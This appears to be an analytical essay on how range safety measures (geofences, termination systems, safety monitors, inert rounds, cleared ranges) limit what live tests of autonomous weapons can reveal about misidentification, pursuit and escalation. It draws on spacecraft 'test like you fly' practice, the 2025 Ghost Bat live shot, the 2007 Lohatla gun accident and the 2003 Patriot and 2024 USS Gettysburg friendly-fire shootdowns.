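# What safety-restricted live tests can and cannot show about dangerous behavior in autonomous weapons

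## Live weapons tests, range safety and the three behaviors at issue

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before armed forces issue such weapons to units, they conduct live tests, which use the real weapon or vehicle in the physical world rather than a simulation. A live test is usually heavily restricted. The weapon has to stay inside a fixed boundary, someone stands ready to stop it, the warhead often contains no explosive, and nobody is on the ground where it might come down. These restrictions protect people and property, but they also limit what a test can reveal about how the weapon would behave in a war. The extent of that limitation matters a good deal to whoever must decide whether troops should have the weapon.

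### Degrees of autonomy

The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). In the directive, selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the definition depends on what the human operator does and has little to do with technical sophistication. The Israeli Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

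A current example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and then dives onto it). Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, says Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator and no radio link.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may track targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself in. Many "fire and forget" missiles belong in this category. So do early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. A person flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, though its guidance could keep pursuing the chosen target if the link dropped. The operator may also select a "specific target group", which the Department of Defense directive explains as something like a particular formation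 of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon. One typical use is defending a ship or base against more incoming missiles than a crew could handle one at a time. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. The same drone can therefore change categories when its users follow different rules, so a tester has to know which rules a trial covers.

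Human supervisors can have less control over a weapon than the word "supervised" suggests. In missile defense, the time to respond may be so short that a supervisor cannot intervene usefully or just trusts the machine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses this problem to show how a human can be present without exercising judgment. Outsiders also often cannot tell which category a weapon was in when it was used. After a 2021 United Nations report on the fighting in Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

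Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, and the American one may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. As of early December 2026, no replacement appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a trial of a single drone tests only one part of the weapon.

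### From developer trials to fielding

Testing begins with contractor testing, in which the developer's engineers test components and then the assembled vehicle, largely to find out what breaks. The military service or agency buying the weapon then carries out developmental testing, which checks the system against its requirements and looks for ways it can fail while the design can still change. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this second stage.

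In the operational test, which comes next, typical users (soldiers or sailors rather than engineers) operate the weapon in realistic conditions, and the results inform the decision to field it. Each service has a test organization for this purpose, separate from the office that manages the purchase. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official above these organizations, approves the test plans for the largest programs and others under the director's oversight, and judges whether the testing was rigorous and realistic enough.

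Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments. Under the Department of Defense directive, a prototype sent to a unit for use in combat counts as fielded, whatever kind of program funded it. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said the directive does not cover laboratory work, pre-prototypes or field experiments. Senior officials review a program before formal development and again before fielding.

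Current practice is less orderly than this sequence. Developers may update the software in an autonomous weapon every week or even every day, so a clean result from an operational test may apply to software that is no longer in use. The older process was based on the assumption that a system stays the same once troops have it. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a continuum instead, in which the stages overlap and testing continues after the military has accepted the system.

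### What a range safety office does

A test range is an area of land, sea or airspace that a government sets aside for trials. Its range safety office decides whether a test can go ahead without undue danger to people and property. Before the trial, the office's analysts work out where the vehicle or its debris could end up if something failed, and use this to set the boundaries. During the trial, safety officers track the vehicle and end the test if it heads somewhere it should not. The office is normally separate from the program that owns the weapon, so that the people who most want the data do not decide whether the test continues.

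Five measures do most of the work:

- A geofence is a boundary at which the vehicle must turn back or stop, or at which the range destroys it.
- A termination system ends the run on command, for instance by cutting the engine or breaking the vehicle up in the air.
- A safety monitor is a person or an independent device that can stop a test run.
- An inert round is a munition with ballast or recording equipment in place of its explosive.
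- A cleared range is ground, water or airspace from which staff have removed everyone the trial does not need.

Autonomy makes range safety harder. Testers can work out where an ordinary rocket might land from its speed, fuel and heading, but a vehicle that picks its own course could go anywhere its fuel will take it unless something outside its main software prevents that. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers may also have to run trials before anyone fully understands the risks, and a prominent unsafe test could make the military lose confidence in autonomous systems altogether. The restrictions are reasonable because a trial is partly meant to find out whether the weapon is dangerous, and the range has to plan for the possibility that it is.

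### Misidentification, pursuit and escalation

Misidentification occurs when the software classifies a person or object as something to attack, but commanders did not intend to attack it. The software might mistake an ambulance for an armored personnel carrier, for example. If the weapon then uses force, the result is an unintended engagement, the Department of Defense directive's term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon on a range can misidentify something without hurting anyone, and an unintended engagement can have other causes, such as enemy jamming or an operator's mistake.

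Pursuit beyond intended limits means continuing an engagement past the time, or outside the area, that the commander had in mind. The target may still be correct. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits should break off or get further input from an operator, but those limits can be hard to determine. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, even inside the original search area. A longer search makes the eventual strike less like the one the commander approved.

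Escalation is an exchange of force that grows beyond what the commanders meant to start. For example, a drone fires on a patrol boat, a nearby warship returns fire, and other drones register the return fire as a new threat. Each step might follow the rules that programmers or commanders set. The directive's glossary has no entry for escalation, understandably, since it is a property of an encounter rather than of a single weapon. An opponent may even want escalation. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that foreign adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. He was concerned that a host country might then restrict American bases or overflights.

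### The case against relying on restricted tests

All three behaviors depend on something outside the weapon. Misidentification requires something the software can mistake for a target, pursuit requires a target that keeps moving and enough room to follow it, and escalation requires an opponent who responds. A range safety office removes these conditions because they are more or less the ones in which people get killed. A weapon with one of these faults will therefore tend to produce the same series of clean runs on the range as a weapon without it.

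More runs do not help. A result separates two hypotheses only so far as one of them predicts it better than the other does. If the runs are independent, then after *n* clean runs the odds that the weapon is sound, as against faulty, change by a factor of

[P(clean run if sound) ÷ P(clean run if faulty)]ⁿ

In a hypothetical case, a faulty weapon attacks an ambulance in one out of ten encounters with one, and a sound weapon never does. Fifty encounters without an attack multiply the odds that a weapon is sound by (1 ÷ 0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194, which is strong evidence. If there are no ambulances on the range, both weapons pass every run. Each clean run then multiplies the odds by 1, so even fifty thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged.

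This argument is compatible with the fact that range trials establish whether the engine starts and whether the seeker can hold a target. It also holds when testers are careful. If anything, it gets stronger as they take more care, because a more cautious range removes more of the dangerous conditions.

Engineers can often extrapolate from conditions on the range to untested ones when they are dealing with physical components. If they know how a wing bends under one load, they can usually estimate how it bends under a slightly larger one. They have much less to go on with software that learned from examples. The Department of Defense guidebook lists "black box" components as a source of unknown performance in untested scenarios. It also warns of systems that look effective in early, highly controlled testing but turn out to be ineffective in realistic conditions.

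The argument is vulnerable where it claims that the restrictions remove the relevant conditions *entirely*, because the ratio equals 1 only if they do. If the range still contains something the software could mistake for a target, clean runs provide some evidence, and the dispute is then about how much.

### Two replies

One reply is that testers can record a weapon's decisions even when they prevent the consequences. A weapon loaded with inert rounds still selects targets, so if its software picks out a mock ambulance, the log will contain the error. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends test equipment that logs data from inside the system's decision-making and lets testers alter sensor readings or inject software faults, with an emergency stop available.

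That seems right within limits. It is most convincing for misidentification, where the error happens inside the weapon at a moment that a recorder can capture. It is less convincing for pursuit, because when an outside safety monitor stops a run, the log ends there and what the weapon would have done next is unknown. Escalation is harder still, because it also depends on the other side's decisions. Even in the best case, a recorder captures only the decisions that the test scene prompts the weapon to make. The guidebook says that injected test conditions may miss some of the complexity of real environments.

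The other reply is that live tests were never meant to be the only evidence. Engineers can run a simulated weapon through thousands of crowded streets at no risk to anyone. They can also link real vehicles with people in simulators and computer-generated forces (live, virtual and constructive testing), or prove mathematically that code has some property. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends all of these, along with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie the evidence from each method to a claim such as "this system is safe enough for this use". A live test then only has to check whether the simulation matches reality where the two can be compared, and the simulation covers the rest.

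If this reply succeeds, the argument against restricted tests is correct but matters little, just as it matters little that a crash test with dummies injures no one. But the reply succeeds only if the other evidence doesn't have the same gap. A simulation of a crowded street has to be checked against real-world data, which a range with no crowded street can't provide. The guidebook acknowledges that simulated environments often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare, and that adversaries actively conceal how they would behave in a future conflict. It also notes the risk that program staff will base decisions on invalid simulations because nobody had real-world data to check them against.

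## How range safety measures change the weapon being tested

How much a restricted test can reveal depends on which restrictions the range used and how they affected the run. Using an inert round doesn't change which target a weapon selects, but clearing the range may leave it no targets to choose between. Spacecraft engineers face a similar problem because they can't fly a whole mission on the ground, and they have developed a fairly systematic way to track what their tests leave out.

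### Test as you fly

"Test as you fly" is the rule that engineers should test a system in the configuration and conditions in which people will use it, and examine every exception. It was already established practice in spacecraft engineering in 1999, when NASA lost two Mars missions within three months. In September, Mars Climate Orbiter failed to reach orbit because the contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric ones. In December, NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander and the two small probes that had traveled with it.

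NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concludes that the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its sensors falsely signaled a landing when its legs unfolded during the descent, and the software shut off the engines in midair. A test of the whole lander could have caught this, but a design error had left the sensors miswired, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring. The lander also transmitted no data during the descent, so investigators never learned whether it reached the final, engine-powered part. NASA's *Test as You Fly, Fly as You Test, and Demonstrate Margin* (2002) draws the lesson that ground tests and simulations must match the planned mission, plus a margin.

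The Aerospace Corporation, which works for the US military on space systems, turned the rule into a procedure called "test like you fly". *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016) illustrates it with WIRE, a NASA infrared telescope that failed just after its launch in March 1999. When the spacecraft switched on the unit that fires its explosive devices, a chip inside started up in an undefined state and triggered the release of the telescope's cover, and all the coolant escaped. The stray pulse came within 14 milliseconds. In ground tests, a simulator had stood in for the explosive devices, with a 23-millisecond delay to protect some relay contacts, so the pulse was over before the simulator could register it. Repeating the tests would not have helped, because the fault appeared only after the chip had gone without power for hours, and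 nobody left it off for that long during component tests.

White and Tilney accept that testing exactly as you fly is usually impossible. In their procedure, engineers first identify which faults could end the mission. For each test, they then list the differences from the mission that bear on one of those faults. They ask what flaw each difference could hide, what the worst outcome would be, and whether the flaw might appear only in combination with another condition. Then they either rule the flaw out by other means or manage it as a risk. To keep the list manageable, they can ignore differences with no credible link to a serious fault.

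Testing rules out a flaw more reliably than analysis does. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* treats a critical fault as a continuing risk to the program if engineers have cleared it only by analysis, because an analysis can include only the factors known at the time.

White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, displays the exceptions in a simple grid, with the phases of a mission down the side and features such as environment, timeline and initial conditions across the top. Each cell is marked "can", "should" or "can't", depending on whether engineers can test that feature as flown. The phase in which the spacecraft finds the Sun, for instance, is marked "can't" for environment.

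In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues at NASA propose a similar process for the Artemis Moon program. Engineers would score every gap between test and flight, report the remaining risk to program managers and store it all in one database. Gill and colleagues also describe a common failure, in which programs accept the gaps at the end, when little time or money is left to address them.

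Weapons testers could adopt most of this by treating each range safety measure as an exception and asking which fault it might hide. The first step transfers least well. Spacecraft engineers know what "as you fly" means because they wrote the timeline the spacecraft follows. Nobody has a timeline for a future war, so a list of exceptions can only be as good as the testers' assumptions about combat.

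### Geofences and termination systems

Range safety measures affect a run in four ways. Some prevent injuries but still let the weapon choose and fire, so the log can show the whole mistake. Some stop the run, so the log is good up to that moment. Some substitute a part, such as a recorder for a warhead. Testers can try the real part separately, although WIRE shows that a fault may appear only when that part operates with the rest of the system. Others exclude a condition, so the situation never arises and there is nothing to log. Most of the five measures have more than one of these effects.

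A geofence has no effect before the vehicle reaches the boundary only if a separate device enforces it. If the boundary is part of the navigation software, the planner will reject every route that crosses it, and may also drop a target that is about to leave the area in favor of one that is staying put. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe a July 2023 flight test of a large uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A, controlled by neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. The networks computed roll rate and throttle from inputs that included the aircraft's own state, outside objects and "safety limits". In a design like that, a limit can affect how the aircraft flies even far from the boundary, so a flight under one set of limits is fairly weak evidence of how the same networks would behave under another.

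Testers can partly work out how a geofence changed a weapon's behavior. They can have the software log the routes it rejected, or they can replay recorded sensor data through it with the boundary removed and see whether it picks a different course. The replay can show only the first change of course, because after that the recorded camera images no longer match where the weapon would be, and a simulator has to generate new ones.

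The boundary also affects how people plan the test. A run stopped at the edge is called a censored run, because the weapon's next move stays unknown. To avoid this, planners have a reason to start the target near the middle of the range and keep it slow, which makes long chases rare even in runs that nobody stops. But if troops will use the same geofence in combat, a run that reaches it tests something they will rely on.

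A termination system changes the weapon less, as long as no one uses it. It normally adds equipment, such as a radio receiver, that the fielded weapon may lack. White and Tilney count such additions as exceptions too, because equipment present only during the test can mask a flaw. For an autonomous weapon, the most important addition may be the radio link. If the weapon is meant to work without a link, but testers must end the run whenever the link drops, no trial can show how the weapon behaves without one.

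If the operator sends the termination command, the log omits the rest of the engagement but often includes the decision that prompted the command. A system that can reliably destroy the vehicle may also allow a more realistic test than the range would otherwise permit, because the operator can let the vehicle do more before stepping in.

### Monitors on a range and operators in combat

A safety monitor that adds nothing to the weapon's inputs can still have a large effect on the results, because monitors tend to stop the runs in which the weapon behaves strangely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* gives an example from Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon research agency DARPA developed dogfighting software that easily beat a human pilot in simulation, then put it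 in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off and take over. According to Wallin, many of the novel behaviors that had excited the developers in simulation led the pilots to shut it down right away.

The pilots may well have been right to intervene, but the completed runs were a biased sample because they left out the software's most unusual behavior. The bias can also affect later versions, since developers who want complete runs have a reason to train away whatever makes a test pilot nervous. That could make the weapon safer, or just make it look more conventional in the situations that test pilots have seen. A log can help if it records the state of the aircraft, the command the software was about to carry out and the monitor's reason for stopping the run. Engineers can continue the run from that point in simulation, but they then rely on the simulator for the part that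 worried the pilot.

A range monitor's successful interventions are not evidence that operators will intervene successfully in combat. The monitor usually has one job, a briefing on the planned run and a good view of the vehicle. Stopping the run means losing a test slot. An operator in combat may be watching several weapons while doing other work, over a link that the enemy is jamming, and stopping an engagement might let an incoming missile through. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that safety is harder to ensure when human oversight is "remote, nontechnical, aggregated, inconsistent, or time-lagged", and nearly all of these terms describe a command post better than a range control room.

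Workload alone can stop an operator from reviewing strikes properly. Suppose an operator needs six seconds to judge whether a proposed strike is acceptable, and each drone proposes one strike a minute. With one drone, the operator is busy for a tenth of the time. With 20 drones, each minute brings 120 seconds of judging, so at least half of the strikes would get less than six seconds of review or none. These numbers are hypothetical, but a test with one drone and one attentive monitor would not reveal the problem at any plausible values. According to the guidebook, an operator's mental load can change dramatically when several systems work together, and current metrics rely on test cases that do not treat people and machines as partners.

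The monitor and the operator also err in opposite directions. A cautious monitor stops runs that would have turned out fine, which makes the weapon look less capable than it is. An overloaded operator lets bad engagements continue, and the range results will understate how often that happens.

Testers can reduce both errors by giving the two jobs to different people. A typical user supervises the weapon with a realistic workload and an ordinary display, while a separate monitor steps in only at physical limits agreed in advance. Testers can then see from the log when the user tried to stop an engagement or failed to notice that one needed stopping. The user still knows that a monitor is there and that nobody is likely to die, and testers can do little about that.

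### Inert rounds and cleared ranges

Using an inert round instead of a live one has little effect on the weapon's decisions up to release, if the two match in weight, shape and electrical connections. For a first shot, the inert round can produce better data, because a recorder in place of the explosive may survive the impact. Engineers can estimate what the explosion would have damaged from the point of impact and separate warhead tests.

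A round that can't explode produces no smoke or fire on impact and usually leaves the target standing. Software that looks for damage to decide whether to attack again therefore receives the wrong input, unless the range sends it an artificial message that the target is dead. In that case, the test skips the damage assessment. WIRE suggests that, in tests of arming and firing circuits, a stand-in that responds more slowly than the real fuze can hide a pulse that would have set off a live warhead. People may also handle a round less carefully once they know it can't explode.

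Clearing the range changes the weapon's inputs more than any other safety measure. As in the earlier example of a range with no ambulances, the software has fewer chances to make a serious error, so logging is much less useful than it is with an inert round.

A cleared range also makes the human operators look better. They know from the briefing that anything moving there is probably a target, so approving a strike takes hardly any judgment. If the weapon proposes a doubtful target and the operator approves it, the strike may be correct only because the range contained nothing else.

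A grid like White's can show the effects on the three behaviors. Its entries apply to tests in which the log is complete and testers have not added mock civilians or a live opponent.

| Measure | What it does to the run | Misidentification | Pursuit beyond intended limits | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Constrains choices or stops the run | Little lost inside the boundary | Mostly lost, since the run ends or turns back where the pursuit would go too far | Partly lost, since the encounter cannot spread |
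| Termination system | Stops the run and adds equipment | Little lost if the software has already selected a target | Lost after the command | Lost after the command |
| Safety monitor | Stops the run, often when behavior is unusual | Partly lost if the stop comes before target selection | Mostly lost | Mostly lost, since the run ends before an exchange develops |
| Inert round | Prevents the explosion and substitutes a part | Little lost, since the log shows the target | Partly lost, since repeat attacks depend on visible damage | Partly lost, since neither side has damage to react to |
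| Cleared range | Excludes people and objects | Mostly lost | Partly lost, since the target has no traffic or crowd to disappear into | Mostly lost, since nobody makes decisions for the other side |

Reading the grid one row at a time somewhat overstates what a trial can show, because trials normally use several measures at once. Suppose a weapon tends to attack again when its target seems undamaged, and mistakes nearby vehicles for the target during the second attack. An inert round might trigger the repeat attack by leaving the target intact, but with the range cleared there is no other vehicle to hit, and the log records only a harmless second pass. White and Tilney's question about flaws that appear only in combination is meant for cases like this.

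### A live shot at Woomera

Some live tests use a real warhead. On December 8, 2025, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, shot down a target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* describes the test as a milestone for such aircraft. Boeing (2025), the jet's manufacturer, called it an "autonomous weapon engagement" and published the sequence of events.

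Three aircraft took off from separate locations. In the air, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar and command aircraft, took charge of the Ghost Bat. A crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its position, received authorization from the Wedgetail and destroyed the target with a live AIM-120 missile. Moon's *Ghost Bat hits target in live fire* also shows the Ghost Bat carrying an inert version of the missile during the same trial.

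The shot provided good evidence that the aircraft can release the missile, that targeting data can pass between three aircraft quickly enough to be useful, and that the missile can hit its target. A technician told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that ground crews also had to develop new procedures for lifting the missile onto the Ghost Bat, because it sits much lower than a Super Hornet. A simulation would not have shown any of this with the same confidence.

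The test provided very little evidence about misidentification, pursuit or escalation. The Super Hornet identified the target and a person authorized the attack, so the engagement looks semi-autonomous at most under the American definitions. Boeing mentions no airliner, decoy or friendly aircraft that the Ghost Bat might have confused with the target, and it does not describe the target trying to escape. There was no enemy to shoot back or call for help. Boeing says the Wedgetail operator was there to ensure safety and "engagement oversight". The operator therefore did the jobs of both a range monitor and a combat operator, with only one Ghost Bat and one target to watch.

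A first demonstration can reasonably be limited, but people can conclude too much from it. A Boeing executive said that the shot established the MQ-28 Ghost Bat as "mature" and "combat capable". The next day, the government announced about A$1.4 billion to turn the aircraft into a fully operational asset, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The shot supports the claim that the Ghost Bat can fire at a target that people have found for it. Determining whether it could safely find its own target would require a different test.

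### The case for keeping the measures

The best argument for range safety measures is the accidents that happen when they are missing or fail. On October 12, 2007, a South African air defense unit was firing eight 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at the Lohatla army training center. Defense minister Lekota described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The guns stood 20 meters apart, all facing the same way, with a safety officer present. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

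The cause was disputed. Early press theories included a software glitch, as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reported. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure. Semono's *Lekota* (2008) reports that the board found a broken connection to the gearbox that turns the gun, and sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

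The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, who heads a defense technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht (*Software acquitted*, 2008) that end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc, appeared not to have been in place. An opposition party raised the same question about the pins that limit the firing area, and Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes a quarrel over the minister's failure to publish the completed report. The mechanical fault seems well supported, given the sheared pins in other guns, but it doesn't answer Young's complaint because it explains only why the gun turned, not why nothing stopped it.

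The Lohatla accident is relevant to how ranges should protect people from autonomous weapons, although it was not a case of one going wrong. It happened in a training exercise, and the crews were aiming the guns by hand. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise and fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. The safety officer could hardly have reacted to a burst that lasted less than a second. The guns' computerized safety boundaries worked only in electric mode, and the crews were using manual mode with the barrels clamped. A physical stop that worked in either mode, or more distance between the people and the guns, might have saved the soldiers.

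The same reasoning favors an independent geofence over one inside the software under test, since a software fault could disable the weapon and its boundary together. An independent geofence also leaves the weapon's inputs unchanged until the vehicle reaches the boundary. The safer design is therefore often the more realistic one for geofences, but not for cleared ground, where realism would require putting people near the weapon.

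CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to reflect the particular risks of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly to make testing more efficient. CNAS notes that the risk to human life is different when a vehicle has no crew, although a failure can still be expensive and disruptive. A pilot in the cockpit has good reason to switch off software that does something bizarre at high speed. If the aircraft is uncrewed and flying over empty ground, the range could leave the software running and accept that the aircraft might crash.

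This seems right, and it would recover some of the runs that DARPA's test pilots cut short, but it has limits. Removing the pilot doesn't protect people on the ground, and the soldiers who died at Lohatla were standing beside the guns. Tolerating more crashes could also encourage what the Department of Defense guidebook calls "fly-fix-fly", in which developers correct safety failures only after they happen. And looser rules would help much more with some behaviors than with others. If testers accept losing aircraft, they can allow longer chases and more unusual maneuvers, but they still can't put real civilians in front of the sensors or start a real exchange of fire.

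## Misidentification on a range cleared of civilians and friendly forces

A weapon can't mistake civilians or friendly forces for targets on a range cleared of both. Testers can bring in a few civilian vehicles, but a town contains hundreds, so the test could miss errors that would occur there.

### How a weapon labels what it senses

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on radar images, divides target recognition into two stages. Detection picks out the parts of a large image that might contain a target, and classification assigns each of them to a category. The classifier usually produces a score for each category, and designers choose how high the score for "tank" must be before the weapon treats an object as a tank. Raising this threshold reduces attacks on tractors but increases the number of missed tanks. No threshold eliminates both errors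 unless tanks and tractors always look different to the sensor.

In older systems, engineers wrote the criteria for identifying targets. The Patriot, an American air defense system, recognizes a hostile missile partly by its flight profile. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts such systems, where engineers can trace why an input led to an output, with systems that learn from examples and behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training. The Patriot's record shows that being able to trace an error afterwards doesn't prevent it.

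A weapon's false-target rate depends on how many non-targets the weapon meets and how closely they resemble targets, so it isn't a fixed property of the weapon.

### One error in 2,000

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 2,000 non-targets it meets, and that the encounters are independent. Testers run 100 trials, each with three stand-in non-targets, such as parked civilian cars. That makes 300 encounters, and the chance that the weapon makes no error in any of them is

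(1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The weapon then flies a sortie over a town with 400 non-targets. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A single sortie involves more encounters than the whole test program. The weapon had about an 86% chance of passing its trials with a clean record, and it has about the same chance of making at least one wrongful attack over ten sorties. Statisticians can work out how many clean encounters would rule out such a rate of wrongful attacks, but testers who count runs instead of encounters will badly misjudge the risk.

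The assumption of independence probably makes the range test look better at detecting errors than it is, since real errors probably cluster around particular objects. Suppose the weapon attacks only one kind of civilian vehicle, a water truck with pipes on its roof, and does so in one encounter out of ten. If one in 200 vehicles in the town is one of these trucks, the average error rate is still one in 2,000. A sortie that meets two of the trucks has a 19% chance of a wrongful attack, about the same as before. But if none of the three stand-ins on the range is a water truck, the weapon will pass every run, no matter how many the testers carry out.

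Clustering can also help testers, although it is hard to know which vehicle to bring to the range. If they suspect water trucks and bring one, 20 runs have an 88% chance of exposing the fault.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the battery needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

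The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. A battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) coming directly at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defense.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives a long list of contributory causes:

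- The computer's criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.
- The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
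- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats, with little on false alarms, and had taught them to fire early and trust the system.
- The planned return route ignored the Patriot batteries' likely arcs of fire, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

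If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence.

After this accident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile could launch. On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their carrier, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers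 to ready status, intending only to prepare. Hawley recounts that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so this was in effect an order to fire, and a missile destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It concluded that the Patriot's software, displays and operating philosophy were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries made potentially millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even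 a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

The Patriot's record can look excellent or terrible depending on whether its mistaken engagements are counted against all sorties or against all engagements. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer defended the system by saying that about 99.8% of sorties had gone without a mistaken engagement. By the Board's figures, the rate was above 99.99%. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. A range test with only target missiles in the sky would have reproduced just the nine engagements that went well.

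Testing might have revealed these faults, and the Army already had a good deal of evidence of the danger. The Board's full report is classified, so the public record doesn't show exactly which scenarios the Army had tested. But the Board says that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley's own studies before 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army initially advised against using it. The Army began to rely on the mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. More realistic trials might have made the danger harder to ignore.

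The physicist Theodore Postol suggested a different remedy in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He argued that crews had no reason to fire at any airplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. That is a good point about base rates, but a rule against firing at airplanes would not by itself have saved either aircraft, because both crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

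### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The jets had appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group that night.

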